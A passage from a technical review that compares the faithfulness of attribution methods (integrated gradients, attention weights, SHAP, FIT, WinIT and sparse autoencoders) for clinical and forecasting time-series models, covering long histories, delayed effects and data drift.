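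Six methods were scored by multiplying comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency, then compared by how often each beat the others. Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention beat integrated gradients in four of the six combinations of attention model and task, and ran about 15 times as fast. Integrated gradients beat random scores in all nine combinations of model and task, while DeepLIFT and LIME each lost to random scores in three.

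Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take about 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME, so they tested the methods on about 1,000 cases per task.

Counting wins ignores their size, and there were only six combinations. In one of them, the transformer predicted length of stay with only 24% accuracy, against 59% for StageNet. Fan and colleagues conclude that attention works well when used properly, but they never tested the weights without gradients. Their results favour a post hoc method that needs a model with attention. They also recommend adding attention to recurrent models because, they say, it doesn't harm performance. But StageNet scored lower with attention than without it on nine of twelve measures. Most of the differences were small, though the F1 score for ketoacidosis fell from 0.168 to 0.057.

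Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested plain attention weights in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. Their five models predicted death, readmission and long stays from the first 48 hours of almost 75,000 intensive care stays in two overlapping databases. Four of the models were versions of a transformer, and the fifth combined attention with a recurrent-style network.

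The proposed method is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a trained model's internal vectors from a small number of active features. Each of its 1,280 features covers a few variables during up to four time windows. One feature, for example, combines poor circulation, high lactate and a drug that raises blood pressure. A selector then picks the 64 windows that best account for each patient's prediction. The method is post hoc because all of this happens after the original model is trained.

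Yeo and colleagues tested the methods by removing the top-ranked 10% to 50% of measurements in three ways. They replaced each value with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable, replaced it with the variable's median, or deleted the measurement. The table gives comprehensiveness for one of the transformers, averaged over databases and tasks. WinIT scores a variable by how much the prediction changes when its readings over a window of time are missing.

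| Method | Nearest reading | Median | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.086 | 0.092 | 0.197 |
| Rescaled gradients | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| Attention weights | 0.053 | 0.085 | 0.191 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.052 | 0.036 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.006 |

Integrated gradients rank first when measurements are replaced with medians, while attention weights almost match the sparse autoencoder when measurements are deleted. A similar pattern appears across models. Of the four that provide attention weights, attention beat integrated gradients on three when measurements were deleted, on one when they were replaced with the nearest readings, and on none when they were replaced with medians.

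How each method represents absence probably explains much of this. Yeo and colleagues used the median as the baseline for integrated gradients, so the median test removes information in the same way as the attribution. Attention weights apply to whole measurements, so deletion matches them more naturally. *Explaining by Removing* found the same pattern with images.

Yeo and colleagues treat replacing a measurement with the nearest reading as the main test because it is the most realistic. Their sparse autoencoder came first on four of five models in that test, but on two when measurements were deleted and one when they were replaced with medians. Neither the nearest-reading test nor deletion is correct for every purpose. The nearest reading is realistic but often almost the same as the original, so that test mainly measures whether a brief change mattered. Deletion measures whether the measurement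 mattered at all, and it leaves a shorter record of a kind these models can process.

The selector also has an advantage, because its training rewards windows that reproduce the prediction by themselves and change it when they are missing. This is close to what sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure, though not identical, since the test alters measurements instead of features.

This study also independently tests temporal saliency rescaling. With nearest readings, rescaling beat integrated gradients on all five models, by 0.003 to 0.013. With medians, the two methods scored almost the same. Rescaling therefore seems to help a little, but much less than Ismail and colleagues' results on synthetic data suggest.

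On two models, WinIT's attributions were plausible, in that they were the best at highlighting readings that qualify as severe under doctors' standard organ-failure score, but they scored low on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness. The low comprehensiveness may partly reflect the implementation, because WinIT normally uses a network to generate replacement values, and Yeo and colleagues simply deleted values instead to suit irregular records. They left three other methods out of the main comparison because the adapted versions did little better than random.

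### Do the rankings hold?

Most methods do well in one study and badly in another:

| Method | A good result | A poor result |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | −0.978 on 100 interactions, in the recommendation benchmark | Below random in 4 of 9 combinations, in Turbé and colleagues |
| DeepLIFT | −0.976 on a convolutional network, in the recommendation benchmark | Lost to random in 3 of 9 combinations, in Fan and colleagues |
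| Attention without gradients | Beat integrated gradients on 3 of 4 models under deletion, in Yeo and colleagues | +0.930 on KuaiRand, in the recommendation benchmark |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Beat integrated gradients in 4 of 6 combinations, in Fan and colleagues | −0.308 on 1,000 interactions, in the recommendation benchmark |

Some of these reversals have likely causes. KernelSHAP had only 100 inputs to score in its good result because the benchmark treated each interaction as one input. With 1,000 inputs, its score weakened to −0.823. All three times DeepLIFT did worse than random scores, the model used attention. Fan and colleagues suspect that attention compensates for changes in ways that DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer calculation misses. A general ranking of methods is therefore less useful than results for a similar model with a similar number of inputs.

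Integrated gradients are the most consistent option, beating random scores in every average result these four studies report, though sometimes only slightly. They are therefore a sensible minimum standard for built-in attributions, and a stricter one than random scores or raw attention.

### Who ran the comparison

The evidence in favour of built-in attributions comes mostly from the researchers who designed them. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) reports that its framework, MILLET, gave better explanations than well-known post hoc methods in tests that included 85 standard datasets. The papers introducing TimeSliver, SHAPformer and B-cos BERT also report that their attributions did best in most of their own tests. The two studies with no attribution method of their own to promote, one by Turbé and colleagues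 and one by Fan and colleagues, didn't test a complete built-in attribution.

Comparisons run by a model's designers can be correct, but they may favor the built-in attributions. Designers know how to tune their own models, and they tend to choose tests that fit their idea of a good attribution. SHAPformer's synthetic test, for example, defined removal the same way the model's training did. The B-cos BERT experiments are stronger evidence than most because they compared built-in and post hoc attributions on the same B-cos network, and the built-in ones still scored better.

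The same caution applies to post hoc methods. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (September 2026) explains a convolutional model's grocery sales forecasts by replacing all the inputs with reference values, then restoring the actual values of groups of inputs, such as the recent trend or promotions, in a fixed order. Each group's contribution is the change in the forecast when its values are restored. The starting forecast plus the contributions equals the final forecast, but the contributions depend on the order. In the earlier example with inputs A and B, A's contribution would be 4 if it were restored first and 8 if it were restored second.

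The study compared its ranking of inputs only with a random order. The ranking's average advantage was 0.22 in the deletion test and 0.27 in the insertion test, and it persisted across five random seeds. But it varied greatly between the 30 series, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. The tests also appear to rank individual inputs by a separate SHAP score, since the random seeds control the background sample that SHAP uses. If so, the results support the SHAP ranking but don't test the study's own group contributions.

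## Do attributions stay faithful over long histories and as new data arrive?

Attributions don't reliably stay faithful over time. In long histories, gradients and attention weights can miss early inputs that the model used. Some methods assign importance to the wrong step when an input takes effect late. When neighbouring steps carry the same information, the right attribution is itself hard to define. As new data arrive, only the properties that follow from a model's arithmetic are certain to hold.

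### Early steps fade in recurrent models

A recurrent network passes information forward one step at a time. The gradient from the output back to an early input is therefore a product with one factor for every step in between:

∂S/∂xₜ = ∂S/∂h_T · (∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁ · … · ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ

S is the model's score for a class, hₜ is its internal state at step t, and T is the last step. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) showed that in an LSTM these factors depend mainly on the forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its memory the network keeps at each step. If the gate stays at 0.9, 35% of the gradient remains after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty.

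A tiny gradient at an early step may be accurate, because the model may have lost the information from that step. To show that gradients are misleading, one needs a model that clearly uses steps where its gradients are tiny. Ismail and colleagues generated series of random noise with 100 variables and 100 steps, and marked each series' class by adding 1 to a block of cells or subtracting 1 from it. The table shows how well the gradients overlapped with that block (higher is better).

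| Position of the block | Plain LSTM, accuracy | Plain LSTM, overlap | With input-cell attention, accuracy | With input-cell attention, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The first row proves little, since the plain LSTM's accuracy was close to chance and there was nothing to explain. In the second row, the LSTM classified nearly every series correctly, so it must have used the middle steps, yet its gradients at those steps had vanished.

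Input-cell attention, their remedy, changes what the LSTM receives:

1. At step t, the model collects all inputs so far in a matrix X.
2. A small network turns them into several sets of attention weights: A = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁Xᵀ)).
3. The model multiplies the two, M = AX, so each row of M is a weighted average of past inputs.
4. The LSTM receives M instead of the current input alone.

Input-cell attention connects the last step directly to every input, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the whole chain. The overlap between the gradients and the block became similar for all three block positions. When the block's position varied from one series to the next, input-cell attention raised accuracy from 49.1% to 77.6%. An LSTM with ordinary self-attention over its outputs reached 100% on the same task, but its gradients overlapped less with the block (0.060 against 0.104).

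Stronger evidence came from brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. The model had to identify the task. A model given only the rest period did no better than chance, so a faithful attribution should give that period little importance. But more than 70% of the inputs that the plain LSTM's gradients ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the tenth that the input-cell model ranked highest lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the LSTM relied on inputs that its own gradients had not ranked in the top tenth.

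### Attention spreads thinner as the history grows

Transformers largely avoid this fading, because attention connects past steps to the output directly. But softmax divides a total attention weight of 1 among all the steps, so each extra step reduces the weights of the others. If one hour has an attention score of 5 and all the others have 0, its weight is e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1), where n is the number of hours.

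| History | Hours | Weight of the high-scoring hour |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 24 | 0.87 |
| One week | 168 | 0.47 |
| One year | 8,760 | 0.017 |

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this always happens if the scores stay within fixed limits m and M. Softmax can also divide the scores by a constant θ, the temperature. Every weight α then satisfies

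(1/n) · e^(−(M − m)/θ) ≤ α ≤ (1/n) · e^((M − m)/θ)

The upper limit is the largest possible numerator, e^(M/θ), divided by the smallest possible denominator, n·e^(m/θ). As n grows, this limit approaches zero for every step, however relevant.

The proof extends to whole transformers whose inputs come from a finite vocabulary, because continuous layers keep bounded inputs bounded. The same reasoning should cover inputs from sensors with a limited range. It doesn't cover attention restricted to nearby steps, a temperature that falls as the history grows, or a penalty on distance that increases without limit.

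The proof also doesn't show how soon the flattening matters. In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.69 on a file of about 4,000 tokens, but the largest was 14.78. In the example above, a gap that large would keep the weight at 0.997 over a year. A forecaster with a fixed look-back window always has the same n, so training can produce gaps that suit that n. The danger of flattening is greatest for models that run on longer histories than they trained on, as a hospital model might.

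Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Lowering the temperature when attention was too spread out raised the last two figures only to 57.7% and 14.0%.

Flat weights hurt the model's accuracy before they hurt the explanation. If one hour has a weight of 0.017, the other hours share the remaining 98.3%, and the head's output may come mostly from them. The weights then describe the head's weighted average correctly, but a list of the top few hours explains very little of it. This may partly explain why gradient-weighted attention did worse with 1,000 interactions in the recommendation benchmark.

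Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the flattening in language models. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, they trained models with 345 million parameters on texts of about 8,000 tokens and ran them on longer ones. With full attention, the average entropy of the attention weights rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000, equivalent to going from attention spread evenly over 85 tokens to attention spread evenly over nearly 1,200. Sharpening the attention scores slightly as the text grew halved this increase and largely restored the model's ability to find facts in texts of 32,000 tokens.

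Attention can be concentrated on the wrong text. Two of the models tested let each token attend to a limited number of text blocks, and the entropy of their attention changed little with length. In HiLS, at least one layer ranked a block containing the required fact first in 97% of cases at 8,000 tokens and 98% at 64,000. In NSA, the share fell from 29% to 10% over the same range, a difference between the models that entropy alone would not have revealed.

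Attention can also spread unevenly over long texts. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that, after standard fine-tuning, only 13.5% of a model's attention went to the content of its context because an attention sink dominated.

Two kinds of remedy change softmax itself. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) blames this flattening for failures to find documents in very large collections, and describes multiplying the scores by s·log n, where s is a constant. If the top score exceeds the others by g, the top step then gets n^(sg) times the weight of each other step, instead of e^g times. When sg is above 1, this factor grows faster than the number of competing steps.

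*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) instead uses entmax, a family of functions that includes sparsemax and can give weights of exactly zero. In the earlier example with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, adding a thousand more scores of 0 leaves sparsemax's weights unchanged but lowers softmax's first weight from 0.51 to 0.003. A version of entmax that adjusts to length answered 95.3% of questions correctly in a synthetic memory test with 65,000 tokens, after training on sequences of only 64. This solves the flattening, but sparse weights can still apply to vectors that mix many inputs, as Meister and colleagues found.

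### Effects that arrive late

A hospital model may update its prediction every hour, and a reading may matter only some time after it arrives. Two post hoc methods handle this delay very differently.

Feature Importance in Time, or FIT, comes from Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*. It scores a set of variables S at time t by how much of the prediction's change at that moment they explain:

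I(S, t) = KL( p(y | X₁:ₜ) ‖ p(y | X₁:ₜ₋₁) ) − KL( p(y | X₁:ₜ) ‖ p(y | X₁:ₜ₋₁, x_S,ₜ) )

KL measures the difference between two predictions, and X₁:ₜ is all the data up to time t. The first term measures how much the prediction changes when step t arrives. The second measures how much of that change remains unexplained when the model receives only the new values of S and a generative model fills in the other variables.

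Windowed Feature Importance in Time, or WinIT, looks at later predictions too. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, first measure how much the prediction at time b changes when a variable is missing from time a to time b. Call this i(a, b). The importance of the single reading at time a for that prediction is

I(a, b) = i(a, b) − i(a + 1, b)

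or just i(a, a) when b = a. The final score is the average of I(a, b) over the next N predictions, starting with b = a:

score(a) = (1/N) Σ_b I(a, b)

Near the end of the series, it averages over the predictions that remain.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure spikes at 08:00, and this spike causes the model to raise its predicted risk from 0.1 to 0.9 at 10:00. Temperature does not affect the prediction. Spikes are rare, so the generative model fills any gap with ordinary readings.

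| Score | Blood pressure, 08:00 | Blood pressure, 10:00 | Temperature, 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| WinIT, N = 3 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

FIT assigns no importance to the 08:00 blood pressure spike, because the prediction didn't change at that time. The prediction jumps at 10:00, but by then the history contains the spike, so the model predicts 0.9 whatever the new readings are. Each 10:00 reading therefore seems to explain the whole jump, even the irrelevant temperature. WinIT compares the effects of removing blood pressure from 08:00 onwards and from 09:00 onwards. The first changes the two class probabilities by 0.8 each, and the second changes nothing. WinIT assigns the difference of 1.6, averaged over three predictions, to the 08:00 reading.

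Leung and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which a spike changes the label either immediately or two steps later. The table gives AUPRC for finding the spike. Dynamask, another post hoc method, learns a nearly binary mask that marks the important cells.

| Method | Immediate effect | Effect two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 |
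| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |

FIT failed on delayed effects, which Tonekaboni and colleagues had said were outside the scope of their work. WinIT also misses delays if they are longer than its window. In this test, its results improved until the window covered three predictions, just enough to capture a two-step delay, and then stayed level.

Tonekaboni and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.001 for RETAIN, against 0.866 for FIT, on a version of the task with an immediate effect. RETAIN is a separate model from the recurrent network that the other methods explained, so it may have solved the task differently. Still, although RETAIN's contributions add up exactly to its raw score, this completeness didn't ensure that they identified the spike.

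On real data, deleting a reading to test these methods may not remove all its information, because neighbouring readings repeat some of it. One solution is to also mask every later reading of the same variable. But this removes far more data for methods that favour early steps than for those that favour recent ones. Leung and colleagues found that integrated gradients favoured recent steps. They also tried stopping the mask once the variable had changed by more than one standard deviation, and fixing the total number of masked readings. The relative performance of gradient and removal methods changed with the masking rule, though WinIT ranked first under all three rules when the task was predicting deaths in intensive care. Their models were recurrent and convolutional, not transformers.

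When readings repeat the same information, WinIT also favors the earlier one. If a fever lasts from Monday to Tuesday, removing only Tuesday's reading changes the prediction little, because the generative model can infer the missing value from Monday's. Removing both readings changes the prediction a lot, so Monday gets most of the credit, even if the model being explained uses only Tuesday's value.

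### Direct and mediated influence

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* makes this confusion its main subject. Let x₁ and x₂ be two successive readings. In the paper's first case, the earlier reading partly determines the later one, x₂ = δx₁ + noise, and there are two models:

f₁ = βx₂

f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁

The earlier reading affects the forecast only through the later one under f₁, but also affects it directly under f₂.

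Some methods score x₁ by how much the expected forecast changes once x₁ is known. This change is βδ(x₁ − average) for f₁ and (βδ + γ)(x₁ − average) for f₂. If γ = −2βδ, the two changes have the same size and opposite signs, so an unsigned score is the same for both models. A signed score would differ between them, but both kinds of score attribute importance to x₁ under f₁, even though f₁ never uses x₁.

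The second case is the exact relationship from the first section, x₂ = δx₁, with a third model whose extra term is always zero on real data:

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

With β = 1, γ = δ = 0.5, and readings x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 4, f₁ and f₃ both output 4. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give x₁ and x₂ contributions of 0 and 4 under f₁, but −2 and 6 under f₃.

The paper judges attributions against a graph of dependencies. The graph has an arrow from a past reading to the forecast only if that reading still carries information about the forecast once all the other readings are known. An attribution is faithful if the inputs it scores above a threshold imply the same dependencies as the graph. Models that agree on all real data must therefore get the same attributions, and an input must score zero if the other inputs make it redundant for the forecast.

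By this standard, x₁ should score zero under f₁ and f₃ and above zero under f₂. The table gives some of the results.

| Method | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Models judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 2 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
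| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 3 |

None of the four gradient methods was right on all three models, nor was any of the four methods the paper classes as marginal, such as KernelSHAP and ShapTime. Dynamask was right on all three, but only because a score of 0.01 counts as a detection. With a threshold of 0.02, Dynamask would miss the direct influence in f₂, and TS-MULE would be right about f₁.

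The paper describes FIT, WinIT and Dynamask as the most promising methods because they fill gaps with plausible values. But a method that always returned zero would do as well as FIT and WinIT here. WinIT's zeros are also odd, since its formula should give x₁ a positive score under f₁, as in the fever example. They may result from how the experiment applied the method.

KernelSHAP's result contradicts the paper's theoretical claim that every kind of Shapley value credits x₁ under f₁. KernelSHAP fills in hidden inputs without regard to the visible ones, so x₁ gets no credit if the model ignores it. The claim does hold for Shapley values that average over hidden values consistent with the visible inputs. SHAPformer learns such averages, so it would probably give x₁ half of βδ(x₁ − average) under f₁ and fail the second condition.

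### Should models that agree get the same attribution?

According to the paper, f₁ and f₃ should get the same attribution because they never differ on real data. This argument has some merit, since a model's response to impossible inputs may be an accident of training, and an attribution that depends on that response describes situations users will never face.

But f₃ does use x₁. If attributions depended only on forecasts for real data, an auditor couldn't distinguish a model that uses race from one that uses a perfect substitute for it. The two models' outputs also no longer match if a sensor fault changes the second reading from 4 to 5, since f₁ outputs 5 and f₃ outputs 5.5.

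The paper's conditions also make sense only when each reading carries some information of its own. If x₂ = δx₁ exactly, each reading determines the other, so each is redundant once the other is known. The second condition then requires zero attribution for both, although together they determine the forecast completely. The graph described in the paper's text would therefore have no arrows, but the paper draws one from x₂ to the forecast.

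Attributions should therefore be able to differ between two models that compute differently, as long as we specify which input changes each attribution covers. If only realistic changes count, we can't remove x₁ alone, so it makes sense to treat the pair of readings as one unit. Removing both readings lowers the outputs of f₁ and f₃ by 4 each.

### Retraining, drift and longer horizons

Retraining can change a model's attributions even when its accuracy stays the same. The retraining tests of SHAPformer and PatchDecomp described earlier measure how much chance affects the attributions, but not how they change when a model trains on a year of new data, as a grid operator's would.

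Leung and colleagues come a little closer, because they trained on five different subsets of their data. For the delayed spike, DeepLIFT's AUPRC had a standard deviation of 0.143 across the subsets, while WinIT's was only 0.009. So an attribution method can find the right step for one version of a model and miss it for another.

More training can also damage a model's handling of long histories without any sign of it on short ones. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, one of Hu and colleagues' models, which had no position codes, improved from 82.3% to 88.7% accuracy on texts of 8,000 tokens but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% on texts of 128,000 tokens. It seems to have learned positions that made sense only within the training length. Hu and colleagues measured retrieval, not attribution, but testing this model's attributions only on short texts would have missed the lengths at which the model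 failed.

When the data drift, an attribution can change because the inputs, the model or the baseline changed. In the first section's example, the load of 9 GW at 08:00 contributed 0.5 GW to the linear forecast because the baseline, the average load, was 8 GW. If demand grows and the operator updates the average to 9 GW, the same reading contributes zero, even though the model hasn't changed. Computing attributions for both the old and new models on the same old records, against one fixed baseline, would isolate the effect of the model.

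Built-in designs differ in how much drift can affect their faithfulness. NATM's formula guarantees that its contributions add up to its output for any input, and that removing one never alters another. Drift can make such a model inaccurate, but its contributions will still match its output. The same is true of TimeSliver's exact contributions.

Properties that come from training are less likely to hold as new data arrives. SHAPformer's prediction when the holiday flag is hidden depends on the share of holidays in its training data. In the earlier example, with a holiday on one day in ten, that prediction was 8.7 GW. If holidays became twice as common, the correct average would be 8.4 GW, but the model would keep using 8.7 GW until someone retrained it. On an ordinary day with a load of 9 GW, revealing the flag would then add 0.3 GW instead of 0.6 GW. The attribution would still describe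 the model, but it would no longer be true to the data, and SHAPformer would lose one of its claimed advantages.

Concept names could drift in the same way. In the closest experiment, van Sprang and colleagues shifted timestamps and tested whether correcting a concept restored the forecast, but they did not test whether the concept's attribution stayed faithful. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods* also leaves open whether its dependency graphs still hold when the data change.

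Different past steps may drive forecasts for the next hour and the next three days, so *NVExplain* scores each past step separately for each of 72 future steps. It measures how much the model's internal vector changes as the input window moves forward, then multiplies each change by e^(−a/s), where a is the change's age in steps and s is larger for more distant forecasts. The measured changes are the same for every horizon, so the scores differ between horizons only because of s, which the method's designers chose. The gradual fading of influence into the past is therefore partly a product of the formula.

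The scores were tested by replacing the top-ranked steps with averages. A future step passed if this changed its forecast enough, and clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked steps did. The table gives the percentage of future steps that passed.

| Attribution | Transformer temperature | Exchange rates | Flu-like illness | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVExplain | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |
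| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| Attention weights | 21.8 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 54.2 |
| Random | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 |

Attention weights did worse than random scores on two of the four datasets. NVExplain did best on the transformer temperature dataset, where the model's internal vectors were about twenty times as sensitive to small changes in the input as on any other dataset, so a method can pass this test without stable vectors. But the percentages combine all 72 future steps, so we can't tell at which steps the failures occurred. PatchDecomp computes separate weights for each part of its forecast, so repeating its masking test one part at a time would directly test whether its contributions become less faithful further ahead.
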